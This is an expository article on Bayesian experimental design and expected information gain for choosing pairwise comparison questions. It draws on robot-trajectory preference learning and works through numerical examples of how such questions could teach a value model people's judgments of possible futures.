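# Choosing which described futures people should rate: Bayesian experimental design and information gain

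## What is being asked, and why does the choice of question matter?

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing which measurement to make next. The experimenter lists the hypotheses that seem possible and gives each a probability. They then calculate how much each available experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and run the one with the largest expected reduction. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in psychology, physics, bioinformatics, neuroscience and engineering.

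The measurement can also be a question to a person, and the unknown quantity can be what that person values. Roboticists have worked out this case in the most detail. A program shows someone two trajectories, which are finite sequences of states and actions of one agent, such as a car or a robot arm. The person picks the better one, and the program uses a series of these picks to estimate how the person wants the machine to behave.

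Judging futures is a larger version of the same task. A future here means a possible state or history of the whole world, and raters see a description of it. For example, a rater might choose between a world with a cure for every disease that now kills children but a single unelected government over the whole planet, and one that keeps both self-government and the diseases. A value model is a function, learned from many such choices, that gives every option a score. Its purpose is to score futures that nobody has rated. No published study appears to have used Bayesian experimental design to select descriptions of whole worlds for human raters. The available evidence comes from related work on robot trajectories, moral dilemmas, chatbot answers, and language models that stand in for human respondents.

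The usual query, or question to a rater, is a choice between two options. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of how developers train chatbots on human judgments, note that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. But the format relies on two assumptions, according to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which concerns rules for automated decisions. The first is that choices between particular outputs are enough evidence about which overall rule a person wants, and the second is that people can always answer decisively. The paper's example is a rule for a runaway trolley. The same person may want the rule to save as many people as possible and also to save members of their own family. A forced choice records an answer from this person even if they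 have no firm one.

### Worlds, pairs and bits

Suppose a designer describes each world by twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as whether people still age, whether one government rules everywhere, and whether farms still raise animals for meat. Each attribute doubles the number of possible worlds, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them, which form about 550 billion pairs. A rater who judged one pair a minute without stopping would need a little over a million years to judge them all.

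Raters don't need to compare every pair. If a consistent rater prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Counting bits is therefore fairer than counting pairs. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*, which describes their software library for learning from comparisons of trajectories, that a choice between two options carries at most one bit. In their example, the user chooses between a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down, and the program learns only which one the user chose.

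A complete ranking of only 1,000 of the worlds, without ties, would take at least about 8,530 two-way comparisons, even if the rater never erred and every question split the remaining rankings evenly. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 possible rankings, and k two-way answers can tell apart at most 2^k of them, so the number of answers must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of rankings. At one comparison a minute, this would take eighteen eight-hour working days and cover about a thousandth of the worlds. Under the same assumptions, ranking all 1,048,576 would take some 19.5 million comparisons, or more than a century of eight-hour days.

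As in the game Twenty Questions, twenty yes-or-no answers are just enough to find out which of the 1,048,576 worlds someone has in mind. But finding out how that person ranks all of them takes nearly a million times as many answers if any ranking is possible.

So a few hundred answers can be enough only if the method rules out most rankings in advance. The set of value functions that the method treats as possible is its hypothesis space. The simplest way to structure that space is additively: each attribute has a weight, and a world's score is the sum of the weights of the attributes it has. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) make this assumption for trajectories in *Asking Easy Questions*. A trajectory ξ has a list of measured features Φ(ξ), the person has a list of weights ω, and the reward R(ξ) is the weighted sum ω·Φ(ξ). Learning the reward function then only requires learning ω. With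 twenty attributes, there are twenty unknown numbers instead of a million scores. If each weight can take sixteen equally likely levels, the total uncertainty at the start is 80 bits, and 80 perfect answers would in principle be enough.

But an additive function cannot express the view that long life is good in a free society and bad in a prison state. Adding a weight for every pair of attributes would allow for this, but it would add 190 unknowns and require 840 bits instead of 80. The rater's real values may also fit no hypothesis in the space, which is a separate and serious problem. Reward models for chatbots, which are value models whose options are chatbot answers, usually take their features from inside a language model and have far more than twenty. Liu and colleagues list 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

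Structure in a ranking reduces the number of questions needed only if the questions are chosen to exploit it. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) assumes that the n objects to be ranked correspond to points in a d-dimensional space, that the ranking agrees with distances in that space, and that every answer is correct. A questioner who uses earlier answers to choose each comparison can then find a typical ranking with a number of comparisons that grows as d log n, while one who picks pairs at random needs almost all of them. For 1,000 objects in five dimensions, that means on the order of 50 comparisons, up to a constant factor, instead of nearly 499,500. Roughly speaking, earlier answers already imply the outcome of most pairs, and random selection rarely picks the few whose outcome is still open. The result assumes an exact ranking and a rater who is always right, so it shouldn't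 be read as a forecast of the savings with real people, who make mistakes and from whom an approximate ranking would be enough.

### From an answer to a probability

Because people do make mistakes, the method needs a response model: the assumed probability of each answer, given the rater's true values. The standard choice is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley–Terry or Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If V(A) and V(B) are the scores that the rater's true value function gives to two options, and d = V(A) − V(B) is the difference, then

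P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two options are equally good, the rater picks each with probability 0.50. If their scores differ by 1, the rater picks the better one with probability 0.73, which rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.98 for a difference of 4. A rater who follows this model therefore errs often when the scores are close and rarely when they are far apart. Other curves have much the same shape. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) uses the cumulative normal distribution, which follows from adding normally distributed noise to each option's score.

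Only the difference d appears in the formula, so adding 100 points to every world changes no answer. Liu and colleagues conclude more generally that comparisons identify only relative rewards. A value model trained on comparisons alone can therefore rank future A above future B, but it can't indicate whether the rater would find either tolerable. For the same reason, comparisons give no information about the weight of an attribute that is always the same in both options. If both futures in every pair have the same number of people, a thousand answers will leave the weight on population as uncertain as it was before.

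Bayes' rule combines the response model with the learner's earlier beliefs. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before the answer, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. To get the posterior, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the rater's answer under that hypothesis, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1.

In the earlier example of descriptions A and B, we now assume the score depends on two attributes, children's health (which A has) and self-government (which B has). We consider three hypotheses about the rater's weights.

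| Weights (health, self-government) | V(A) − V(B) | Prior | P(picks A) | Posterior if the rater picks A | Posterior if the rater picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | +2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| 2, 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 1, 3 | −2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

If the rater picks A, the three products are 0.50 × 0.88 = 0.44, 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15 and 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024. They add up to 0.614, and 0.44 / 0.614 gives the 0.72 in the first row.

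Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty. For hypotheses with probabilities p1, p2 and so on, it is the sum of −p × log2(p) over all of them, in bits. Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. The prior in the table has an entropy of 1.49 bits, which falls to 1.02 after answer A. After answer B it falls only to 1.46, even though B shifts the probabilities much more, because B goes against the learner's first guess and leaves two hypotheses with similar probabilities. A surprising answer can even raise the entropy. The methods therefore rate a question by its expected information gain, which is the average fall in entropy over its possible answers.

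We would have learned nothing by asking the same rater a different question. Let C be a world with both health and self-government, and D a world with neither. Under each of the three hypotheses, C scores 4 points more than D, so each gives the same 0.98 probability to the answer C. Bayes' rule then multiplies every prior by the same number and divides by the total, so the posterior equals the prior, even though the rater has spent the same minute answering and has probably felt quite sure of the answer.

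### The learning loop

Put together, these parts make a cycle:

1. Hold a probability for every hypothesis about the rater's values.
2. Score the candidate queries with an acquisition function, a formula that measures how useful each would be. Expected information gain is one such formula.
3. Put the best query to the rater.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and go back to the second step with the posterior as the new prior.

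The program builds its candidate queries from a set of options called the query pool. Weights are usually continuous numbers rather than three separate cases, so programs commonly approximate the full distribution with a large sample of weight lists drawn in proportion to their probability.

In each cycle, the program looks only one question ahead and takes the best next question, which is called the greedy approach. Ideally it would plan a whole tree of questions, each depending on the answers before it, but *APReL* notes that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it in reasonable time when the problem is large. *Asking Easy Questions* proves, for a finite query pool and leaving sampling errors aside, that greedy questioning gets at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information of the best sequence after log(1/ε) times as many questions. Guaranteeing 95 per cent of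 the information therefore takes at worst about three times as many questions. The guarantee, like the rest of the calculation, covers only information under the assumed response model.

One could also fix all the questions in advance. Rainforth and colleagues write that choosing them one at a time is usually more effective, because each choice can draw on the answers so far. But the rater has to wait while the program computes each new question, so a program may compromise by picking a batch of, say, ten at once. The ten highest-scoring questions tend to be near copies of one another, so after one answer the other nine are mostly redundant. To avoid this, the batch methods in *APReL* keep a larger group of high-scoring questions and select a subset whose members differ.

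The loop also needs a prior to start from and a rule for when to stop. For robots, the prior can come from demonstrations. Someone steers the arm a few times, and the program starts from weights that make those movements likely. No rater can demonstrate a future, so a value model for futures would have to start from a vaguer prior or from other people's answers. To decide when to stop, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's expected information, for instance for the time it takes to answer, and stop when every remaining query's penalty is larger than its expected information. To set a penalty for time, someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the rater's time is worth.

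*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same cycle well outside robotics, to the game Twenty Questions. A language model proposes a question, lists objects that fit the answers so far, and estimates the answer for each. In training, it is rewarded for questions with high expected information gain and for guessing the object. This more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but a model with 14 billion parameters improved by only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. The experiment is evidence that a program can learn to ask better questions in plain language. It doesn't test whether people can answer hard questions about value, because a second language model gave all the answers, and they were facts about an animal or a plant.

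### Where the method comes from

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) values an experiment by the information it provides. It combines Claude Shannon's measure of information, from communication theory, with a prior over the unknown quantity. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. The field has kept that aim, but it isn't obviously the right one for a value model, which somebody will presumably use to make decisions.

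MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, brought the approach to machine learning to choose which data point a learning program should request next. He derived three criteria, depending on what one wants information about. He warned that all three assume the hypothesis space is correct, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

Houlsby and colleagues extended the method to preferences in 2011. They treated a comparison as a classification problem in which the input is a pair of items and the label is the winner. Their hypothesis space, a Gaussian process, was much less restrictive than a list of weights. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and in its common forms it assumes only that similar items tend to have similar scores. They also rearranged the calculation of expected information gain to use only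 uncertainty about the answer, which has two possible values, instead of uncertainty about an entire unknown function.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) later asked people to compare robot trajectories, because people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and struggle to say how many points a trajectory deserves. Their program generated new pairs of trajectories that obeyed the physics of the car, rather than picking pairs from a ready-made list. In simulated driving, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that chose queries passively or did not generate new ones, and the team then ran a study with human users. Their acquisition function was volume removal, which favours the query expected to eliminate the largest share of the hypothesis space. Two years later,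 Bıyık and colleagues showed that a query with two identical trajectories gets the highest possible score under that formula, and proposed using information gain instead.

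## How is the information in a comparison calculated before it is asked?

The program chooses a query before the rater answers, so it has to average over the answers the rater might give. The response model and the posterior supply all the probabilities needed for this average.

With two equally likely hypotheses, we can do the whole calculation by hand. Under the health hypothesis, the rater puts children's health first. Under the self-government hypothesis, the rater puts self-government first. We can ask one of three queries:

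- Query A offers two worlds that differ only in the design of their banknotes. The rater picks each with probability 0.50 under either hypothesis.
- Query B offers a healthy dictatorship or a democracy in which many children die. The rater picks the dictatorship with probability 0.95 under the health hypothesis and 0.05 under the self-government hypothesis.
- Query C offers a large gain in health at a small cost to self-government, or no change. The rater picks the gain in health with probability 0.95 under the health hypothesis and 0.60 under the self-government hypothesis.

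### One number, two formulas

Expected information gain is the average fall in entropy:

I = H(ω) − E[H(ω | q)]

Here ω is the rater's weights, q is the answer, H is entropy and E is an average over the possible answers. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit. Whichever world the rater picks in query B, the probability of one hypothesis rises to 0.95 and the other falls to 0.05, which leaves an entropy of 0.29 bits. The query's expected information gain is therefore 0.71 bits.

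In query C, the rater picks the gain in health with probability 0.775, which raises the probability of the health hypothesis only to 0.61 and leaves 0.96 bits of entropy. The rater turns it down with probability 0.225, which lowers the probability of the health hypothesis to 0.11 and leaves 0.50 bits. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.86 bits, so query C gains 0.14 bits. Query A gains nothing because neither answer changes the probabilities of the hypotheses.

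A different formula gives the same results:

I = H(q) − E[H(q | ω)]

H(q) is the entropy of the answer under the model's current predictions. H(q | ω) is the entropy that would remain if the rater's values, ω, were known, and E now averages over the hypotheses about those values. The best query is one whose answer is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the rater's values were known.

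| Query | P(first world), health | P(first world), self-government | Predicted P(first world) | Entropy of the predicted answer | Average entropy once the values are known | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

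The model can't predict the answer to A or B at all. With B, this is because it doesn't know what the rater values, so the answer removes most of the uncertainty, whereas with A the rater is choosing at random. Query C is a poor choice because the model can already guess the answer fairly well, and a rater who puts self-government first would choose almost at random.

The two formulas agree because of Bayes' rule, which we can write as

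P(ω | q) / P(ω) = P(q | ω) / P(q).

If we take the logarithm of both sides and average over every combination of values and answers, the left side becomes the fall in entropy about the values and the right side becomes the fall in entropy about the answer.

But the formulas require very different amounts of computation. Using the entropy of the hypotheses means calculating a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate query, so half a million candidate pairs with two possible answers each would need a million posteriors. Using the entropy of the answer requires only the current posterior. Houlsby and colleagues made this rearrangement for Gaussian processes.

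Expected information gain can also be read in a third way. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), which concerns questions to an expert about causal links, proves that it equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior before and after the answer. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is never negative. In the earlier example with three hypotheses, entropy fell much further after the expected answer A than after the surprising answer B. But the divergence is 0.21 bits for A and 0.43 for B, so by this measure the learner learned more from B. The two measures have the same average, 0.29 bits, when weighted by the probabilities of the answers, so the method does not undervalue surprising answers when it is used to choose queries.

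### Volume removal

Volume removal, the criterion that information gain replaced, uses only part of Bayes' rule. The program multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, but skips the final division that would make the products add up to 1. The amount by which their sum falls short of 1 is the volume that the answer removes. The program picks the query with the largest expected removal.

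If the rater picks the dictatorship in query B, the products are 0.475 and 0.025, so half the volume is removed. In query A, the products are 0.25 and 0.25, so half is removed there too. But query A shrinks both hypotheses by the same factor, so dividing by the total would restore the prior exactly. Volume removal skips that division, so it counts a loss that has no effect on the model's probabilities for the two hypotheses.

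A query's volume-removal score is 1 − (p1² + p2² + …), where p1, p2 and so on are the predicted probabilities of the answers. Queries A and B both score 0.50, and query C scores 0.35. The best of the three queries therefore gets the same score as the useless one, and the useless one scores higher than query C.

The 2019 proof by Bıyık and colleagues that identical options get the highest score is short. Suppose the query has K options. Their predicted probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of the squares of K such numbers is smallest when they are all equal, in which case it is 1/K. No score can therefore exceed 1 − 1/K. If the options are identical, the rater picks each with probability 1/K whatever their values, and the score reaches that maximum. Under information gain the same query scores 0, the minimum. (The proof as printed averages the squared probabilities over the hypotheses, whereas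 the program's formula squares the averages. Identical options win either way, but A and B tie only under the program's formula.)

*Asking Easy Questions* explains that earlier researchers got good results with such a criterion because their programs rarely found the true maximum. The search tended to stop at a query that was merely better than its neighbours, and these queries were often informative.

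Even so, the criterion tends to produce nearly identical pairs. Suppose a robot has to learn how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. To halve the range, as in Twenty Questions, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the person can't see the difference. Halving the hypotheses is the best strategy only when the answers are reliable.

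A query is easy in this sense if the response model gives one answer a probability near 1. The model doesn't account for how long the descriptions take to read or how painful the choice is. Query B is easy by this definition, though many people would find it dreadful.

### Estimating the gain from samples

With a sample of weight lists in place of the full posterior, Bıyık and colleagues estimate the gain as follows:

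1. Draw M lists of weights from the posterior.
2. For each candidate query, calculate the probability of each answer under each of the M lists.
3. Average these probabilities over the lists to get the predicted probability of each answer.
4. For each list and each answer, divide the probability from step 2 by the average from step 3, take the base-2 logarithm, and multiply by the probability from step 2.
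5. Add up the results over the answers and average them over the lists. This is the query's estimated gain in bits.
6. Ask the query with the highest estimate.

For query B, we can treat the two hypotheses as a sample of two lists. The health hypothesis contributes 0.95 × log2(0.95/0.50) + 0.05 × log2(0.05/0.50), or 0.88 − 0.17 = 0.71 bits. The self-government hypothesis contributes the same amount, so the average is again 0.71 bits.

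In the experiments, the query pool held 500,000 randomly generated pairs of trajectories, and M was 100. Choosing each question therefore meant calculating about 100 million answer probabilities, which a computer can do quickly when a score is just a weighted sum. The rater can wait much longer when the program has to generate trajectories instead of picking them from a list. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes a study with a Fetch robot arm in which generating each query by volume removal took about 45 seconds, and several participants complained about the delay.

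The estimate is exact for a rater who is certain to have one of the M sampled lists of weights, so its accuracy depends on how well the sample covers the possible weights. The simulated car, tossing robot and Fetch arm had four features each. A hundred lists cover the possible weights on four features far better than they would cover the possible weights on the twenty attributes of a described world.

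For linear models, the samples usually come from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a Monte Carlo method, which means it uses random draws. It starts from some list of weights and proposes a small random change. If the new list is more probable given the answers so far, the algorithm moves to it. If the new list is less probable, the algorithm moves to it with a probability equal to the new list's probability divided by the current list's. After many steps, it has visited each region of weights roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it never has to calculate the total in Bayes' rule.

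A good prior concentrates the samples from the start. In simulations with volume removal, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues gave the learner one demonstration and then ten comparisons. Without the demonstration, the learner needed 30 comparisons to do as well in the driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task, and 20 with the Fetch arm. Three demonstrations were worse than one for the Fetch arm, because good demonstrations are hard to give with it and poor ones moved the prior away from the true weights.

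### Hypotheses that are not weighted sums

Sampling takes more computation with a Gaussian process than with a list of weights. A sampled list of weights gives the score of every trajectory at once, while with a Gaussian process the program would have to sample scores many times for each trajectory.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, avoided this with two approximations. After each answer, the posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so they used the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian process that has the same peak and the same curvature there. They then derived an approximate formula for calculating a pair's information gain without sampling. It depends on the predicted difference between the two scores, the uncertainty about that difference, and the noise in the rater's answers. If the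 two trajectories are identical, the difference is certain to be zero, so the gain is also zero.

They tested the method on a kind of mini-golf, in which a robot chose the speed and angle of a shot. Ten people each gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9, which the robot wasn't given. The robot learned from 15 comparisons under each of three methods, and another five comparisons per person, chosen at random, served as a test.

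| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of the robot's best shot (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

A weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, so it cannot represent a person whose favourite target is in the middle. Choosing the questions well did not make up for this. The learner kept selecting shots near the limits of the robot's range for its questions, and people liked its final shot less than the one from the Gaussian process trained on random questions. The study had only 50 test comparisons in total, but the differences between the first method and each of the others were statistically significant on both measures.

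In simulations, the weighted-sum model learned faster when the true reward was a weighted sum, although the Gaussian process eventually caught up. The Gaussian process is more flexible but takes more computation, which becomes heavy as the number of features grows, and someone still has to choose those features.

For neural networks, programmers often train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points, and treat each network as one sample from the posterior. A pair has a high estimated gain if the networks confidently predict different answers. Other programmers approximate a distribution over the network's parameters, for example with a Kalman filter, which revises an estimate and its uncertainty after each answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a distribution over a reward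 model's parameters and picks the query with the most mutual information between the answer and those parameters.

The criterion also works with other response models. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature in each query its own number for how strongly it influences the person's answer. Under this model, an answer carries no information about the weight of a feature the person is expected to ignore. Maximising information gain therefore favours pairs that differ in the features the person is expected to attend to. This only works if the assumption about their attention is right.

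### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with the Fetch arm. In each task, they drew 100 random lists of true weights and generated answers from the response model. They measured learning by the alignment between true and estimated weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. Its queries also led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal's, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random queries did. Because the simulated answers came from the response model, these results can't show whether real people answer that way.

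The study with real people had 15 participants for driving and tossing and 12 for the physical Fetch arm. Each answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated how easy each choice was on a seven-point scale and found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in driving and tossing. Finally, participants watched the best driving and tossing trajectories under the weights each method had learned, and they preferred those from information gain (p < 0.05).

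That supports information gain over volume removal, but the study didn't include random questions for comparison. Participants had also started by ranking the features in plain language, to help them answer consistently. Someone judging an unfamiliar world may not have such a ranking. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues also cite later work in which easy questions could make people think the robot hadn't understood something it had learned.

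People may also want to answer that two options are about equal. To allow this, the 2019 paper adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference in score that a person notices:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − d))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(picks A) × P(picks B)

Here d is the score of A minus the score of B, and P(picks B) has the same form with −d in place of d. With δ = 1 and equal scores, the person picks each option with probability 0.27 and answers "about equal" with probability 0.46. If A scores 2 points higher, the probabilities are 0.73 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.22 for "about equal". With δ = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary logistic model.

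The extra answer also fixes the worst failure of volume removal, which was giving two identical options the maximum score. With three possible answers, identical options score 0.64 at δ = 1, below the maximum of 0.67. Choosing comparisons by information gain still led to faster learning.

In the simulations, adding an "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both criteria. Discarding the "about equal" answers slowed learning in three of the four tasks, so part of the benefit came from the answers themselves. The option still helped when each simulated person had a different threshold that wasn't given to the learner. All of this evidence is from simulations, because participants in the user study had to choose one of the two trajectories.

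### When to stop

The penalty in the stopping rule can differ between queries. In one version, Bıyık and colleagues gave a smaller penalty to pairs that differed mostly in a single feature, assuming that people understand such pairs more easily. They used 100 simulated people to find the general penalty level at which the rule would stop once alignment had levelled off. With 100 new simulated people, the rule then stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest. Nobody can tune the penalty this way on real raters, because their true weights are unknown.

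The paper also claims to prove that stopping is optimal if and only if every remaining query costs more than its expected gain. The "only if" part is right, because a query that is expected to gain more than it costs is worth asking on average. The "if" part fails when the program can choose its next question based on the last answer.

Here is a counterexample. There are four equally likely kinds of rater. Two care only about people, and of these one wants longer lives and the other a larger population. The other two care only about nature, and of these one wants wilderness and the other well-kept parks. The program can ask three questions:

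- The sorting question sets a world that is good for people against one that is good for nature. Each rater gives the expected answer with probability 0.95, so the question is worth 0.71 bits.
- The people question sets longer lives against a larger population. Raters who care about people answer it reliably, and the rest toss a coin. It is worth 0.50 bits.
- The nature question sets wilderness against parks. It works the same way for raters who care about nature, and is also worth 0.50 bits.

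Suppose a question must gain at least 0.75 bits to justify asking it. At the start, no question does, so the rule stops before asking anything. But if the program asks the sorting question anyway and then follows up on whichever side the rater chose, the follow-up gains 0.95 bits, because it very probably concerns something the rater cares about. Together the two questions gain 1.66 bits, which is more than the 1.50 needed to justify asking both.

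The program can't gain this extra information if it has to fix both questions in advance. The sorting question and the people question together gain only 1.21 bits. After the sorting question, the people question gains 0.95 bits if the rater chose people and 0.05 bits if the rater chose nature, which averages to the original 0.50. If the program picks its second question after receiving the first answer, it skips the people question when the rater chose nature.

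The published proof assumes that a question will never be worth more later than it is now. That is true on average for a question fixed in advance, but not for one the program picks after seeing an answer. So the stopping rule is a reasonable heuristic, but it may end the questions too early when one answer would reveal which follow-up to ask.

### How good is looking one question ahead?

The same gap undermines the 2019 claim that greedy questioning gets 95 per cent of the information of the best sequence with about three times as many questions. The proof relies on submodularity, or diminishing returns. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) explains that an observation "helps more if we have few observations so far". For functions with this property, greedy selection of k items gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best k items.

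Information gain doesn't always have diminishing returns. If we toss two coins and want to know whether they match, seeing the first gives us no information, but then seeing the second gives us the answer. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that returns do diminish under conditional independence. For a questionnaire, conditional independence means that once we know the rater's values, one answer gives us no information about the next. The usual response model assumes this, but a tired rater who starts clicking the left-hand option every time would violate it.

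However, this result applies only to a fixed set of questions. In 2021, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues wrote that information gain has no theoretical guarantee because it is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) and *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) likewise explain that the argument no longer works once the program has observed some answers. The article by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues nevertheless kept the stopping theorem and its proof from submodularity.

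Adaptive submodularity is the corresponding property for questions chosen one at a time. Golovin and Krause (2011) developed it as a generalisation of ordinary submodularity. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) defines it to mean that no observation can increase the expected benefit of a new test. The people question violates this, because its value rises from 0.50 to 0.95 bits after one particular answer. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), the common acquisition functions in this field lack the property. Volume removal has a guarantee for greedy selection, but it covers only the volume removed, and a query with two identical options removes as much as any other.

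A weaker guarantee holds for information gain. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a program that decides what to ask and whom, proves that greedy selection gets at least 63 per cent of the information of the best fixed set of the same size, under conditional independence. To see why, suppose the best fixed questionnaire has k questions and would yield G bits, and the greedy learner has gained g bits so far. Giving the rater the whole questionnaire now would bring the total to at least G, so it would add at least G − g. Under conditional independence, the questionnaire can't add more than the sum of what its questions would add separately. So at least one of them would add (G − g)/k or more, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to G, on average. After k questions at most 37 per cent of the gap is left, and after 3k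 at most 5 per cent.

So the figure of three times as many questions is correct when compared with the best questionnaire written in advance. It does not cover the best plan that adapts to the answers, which may do better. Suppose raters gave the expected answer to the sorting question with probability only 0.80. That question would then yield 0.28 bits, and a greedy learner would start with the people question instead. Two greedy questions would gain 1.00 bit in total, while sorting first and then following up would gain 1.08. The greedy learner loses only 0.08 bits here, but the argument above does not limit how much it could lose in other cases.

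In some problems, adaptive choice selects the same questions as a list fixed in advance. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) studies measurements of a signal with added noise, in a setting where the information in the next measurement doesn't depend on the values measured so far, so a greedy program could choose all its measurements in advance. Comparisons are different, because each answer changes which pairs we expect the rater to find close.

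Noise also affects how well greedy selection works. The result in *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) depends on how clearly the noisy observations separate the possibilities. If the separation is too weak, greedy selection fails to pick informative tests. Under the logistic model, this happens with pairs whose scores are nearly equal, because the answer is close to a coin toss whatever the rater's weights.

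*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a learner with no control over the pairs may see almost nothing but near-ties, and the number of answers it needs to predict the rater's preferences can then grow exponentially with the accuracy required. If the learner can choose any pair, it can estimate the weights themselves efficiently, even from noisy answers. This is a reason to choose the pairs, provided that the rater's values are a weighted sum and the learner can construct the pairs it chooses, but it doesn't show that greedy information gain is close to the best plan.

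All these guarantees apply to learning the weights. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* shows that even the guarantee for fixed sets can fail when the aim is to make a good decision, because several answers together may justify a change of action when no single answer would.

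## What should the questions reduce uncertainty about?

So far, information gain has meant information about the rater's weights, which are the parameters of the value model. But most users of a value model want to predict how the rater would judge other futures, or to pick the best of the possible futures, and few need the weights themselves. A question that helps a lot with one of these aims can be useless for another.

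Suppose that two things about a rater are unknown. Parameter a is +1 if the rater prefers a world federation to a world of independent states, and −1 otherwise. Parameter b is +1 if the rater thinks that history would have gone better had the dinosaurs survived, and −1 otherwise. The two are independent, and each value has probability 0.50. We can ask one of two questions:

- The government question reveals a with 95 per cent reliability, so it is worth 0.71 bits.
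- The dinosaur question reveals b with certainty, so it is worth 1 bit.

Questions about dinosaurs would give us the most information about the parameters, but knowing b would not improve any of the finished value model's predictions. The model will be used on a set of options called the target set, and b never differs within that set because every future still open to us has the same past.

The government question improves the model's predictions. Suppose the model later has to predict the rater's choice between another federation and another group of independent states, and the rater is again 95 per cent reliable. The two answers will agree with probability 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the first answer gives 0.55 bits of information about the second, while an answer to the dinosaur question gives none.

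Picking the best option is a narrower aim than prediction. Suppose a third parameter, c, determines whether the rater thinks a world ruined by drought is worse than one ruined by flood, and a question about this reveals c with certainty. Half of the later comparisons are between the two kinds of government, and half are between the two ruined worlds. Either government is better than either ruined world. Choosing the government the rater prefers brings 10 units of benefit, and choosing the other brings none.

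When the questions inform a decision, the natural measure is the value of information, which is the expected benefit of the best choice after the answer minus the expected benefit of the best choice without it. Without an answer, we would pick a government at random and expect 5 units. After the government question, we would expect 9.5 units, so the question is worth 4.5 units.

| Question | Information about the parameters | Information about later answers | Value of information |
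|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.71 bits | 0.27 bits | 4.5 units |
| Dinosaurs | 1.00 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Ruined worlds | 1.00 bit | 0.50 bits | 0 |

The ruined-worlds question is the best one for prediction, but someone choosing the best future doesn't need to know which ruined world is worse. Bits also don't measure how much is at stake. If the right government added only 0.1 units of value and the rater answered just as reliably, the government question would still give 0.71 bits, but its value would fall to 0.045 units.

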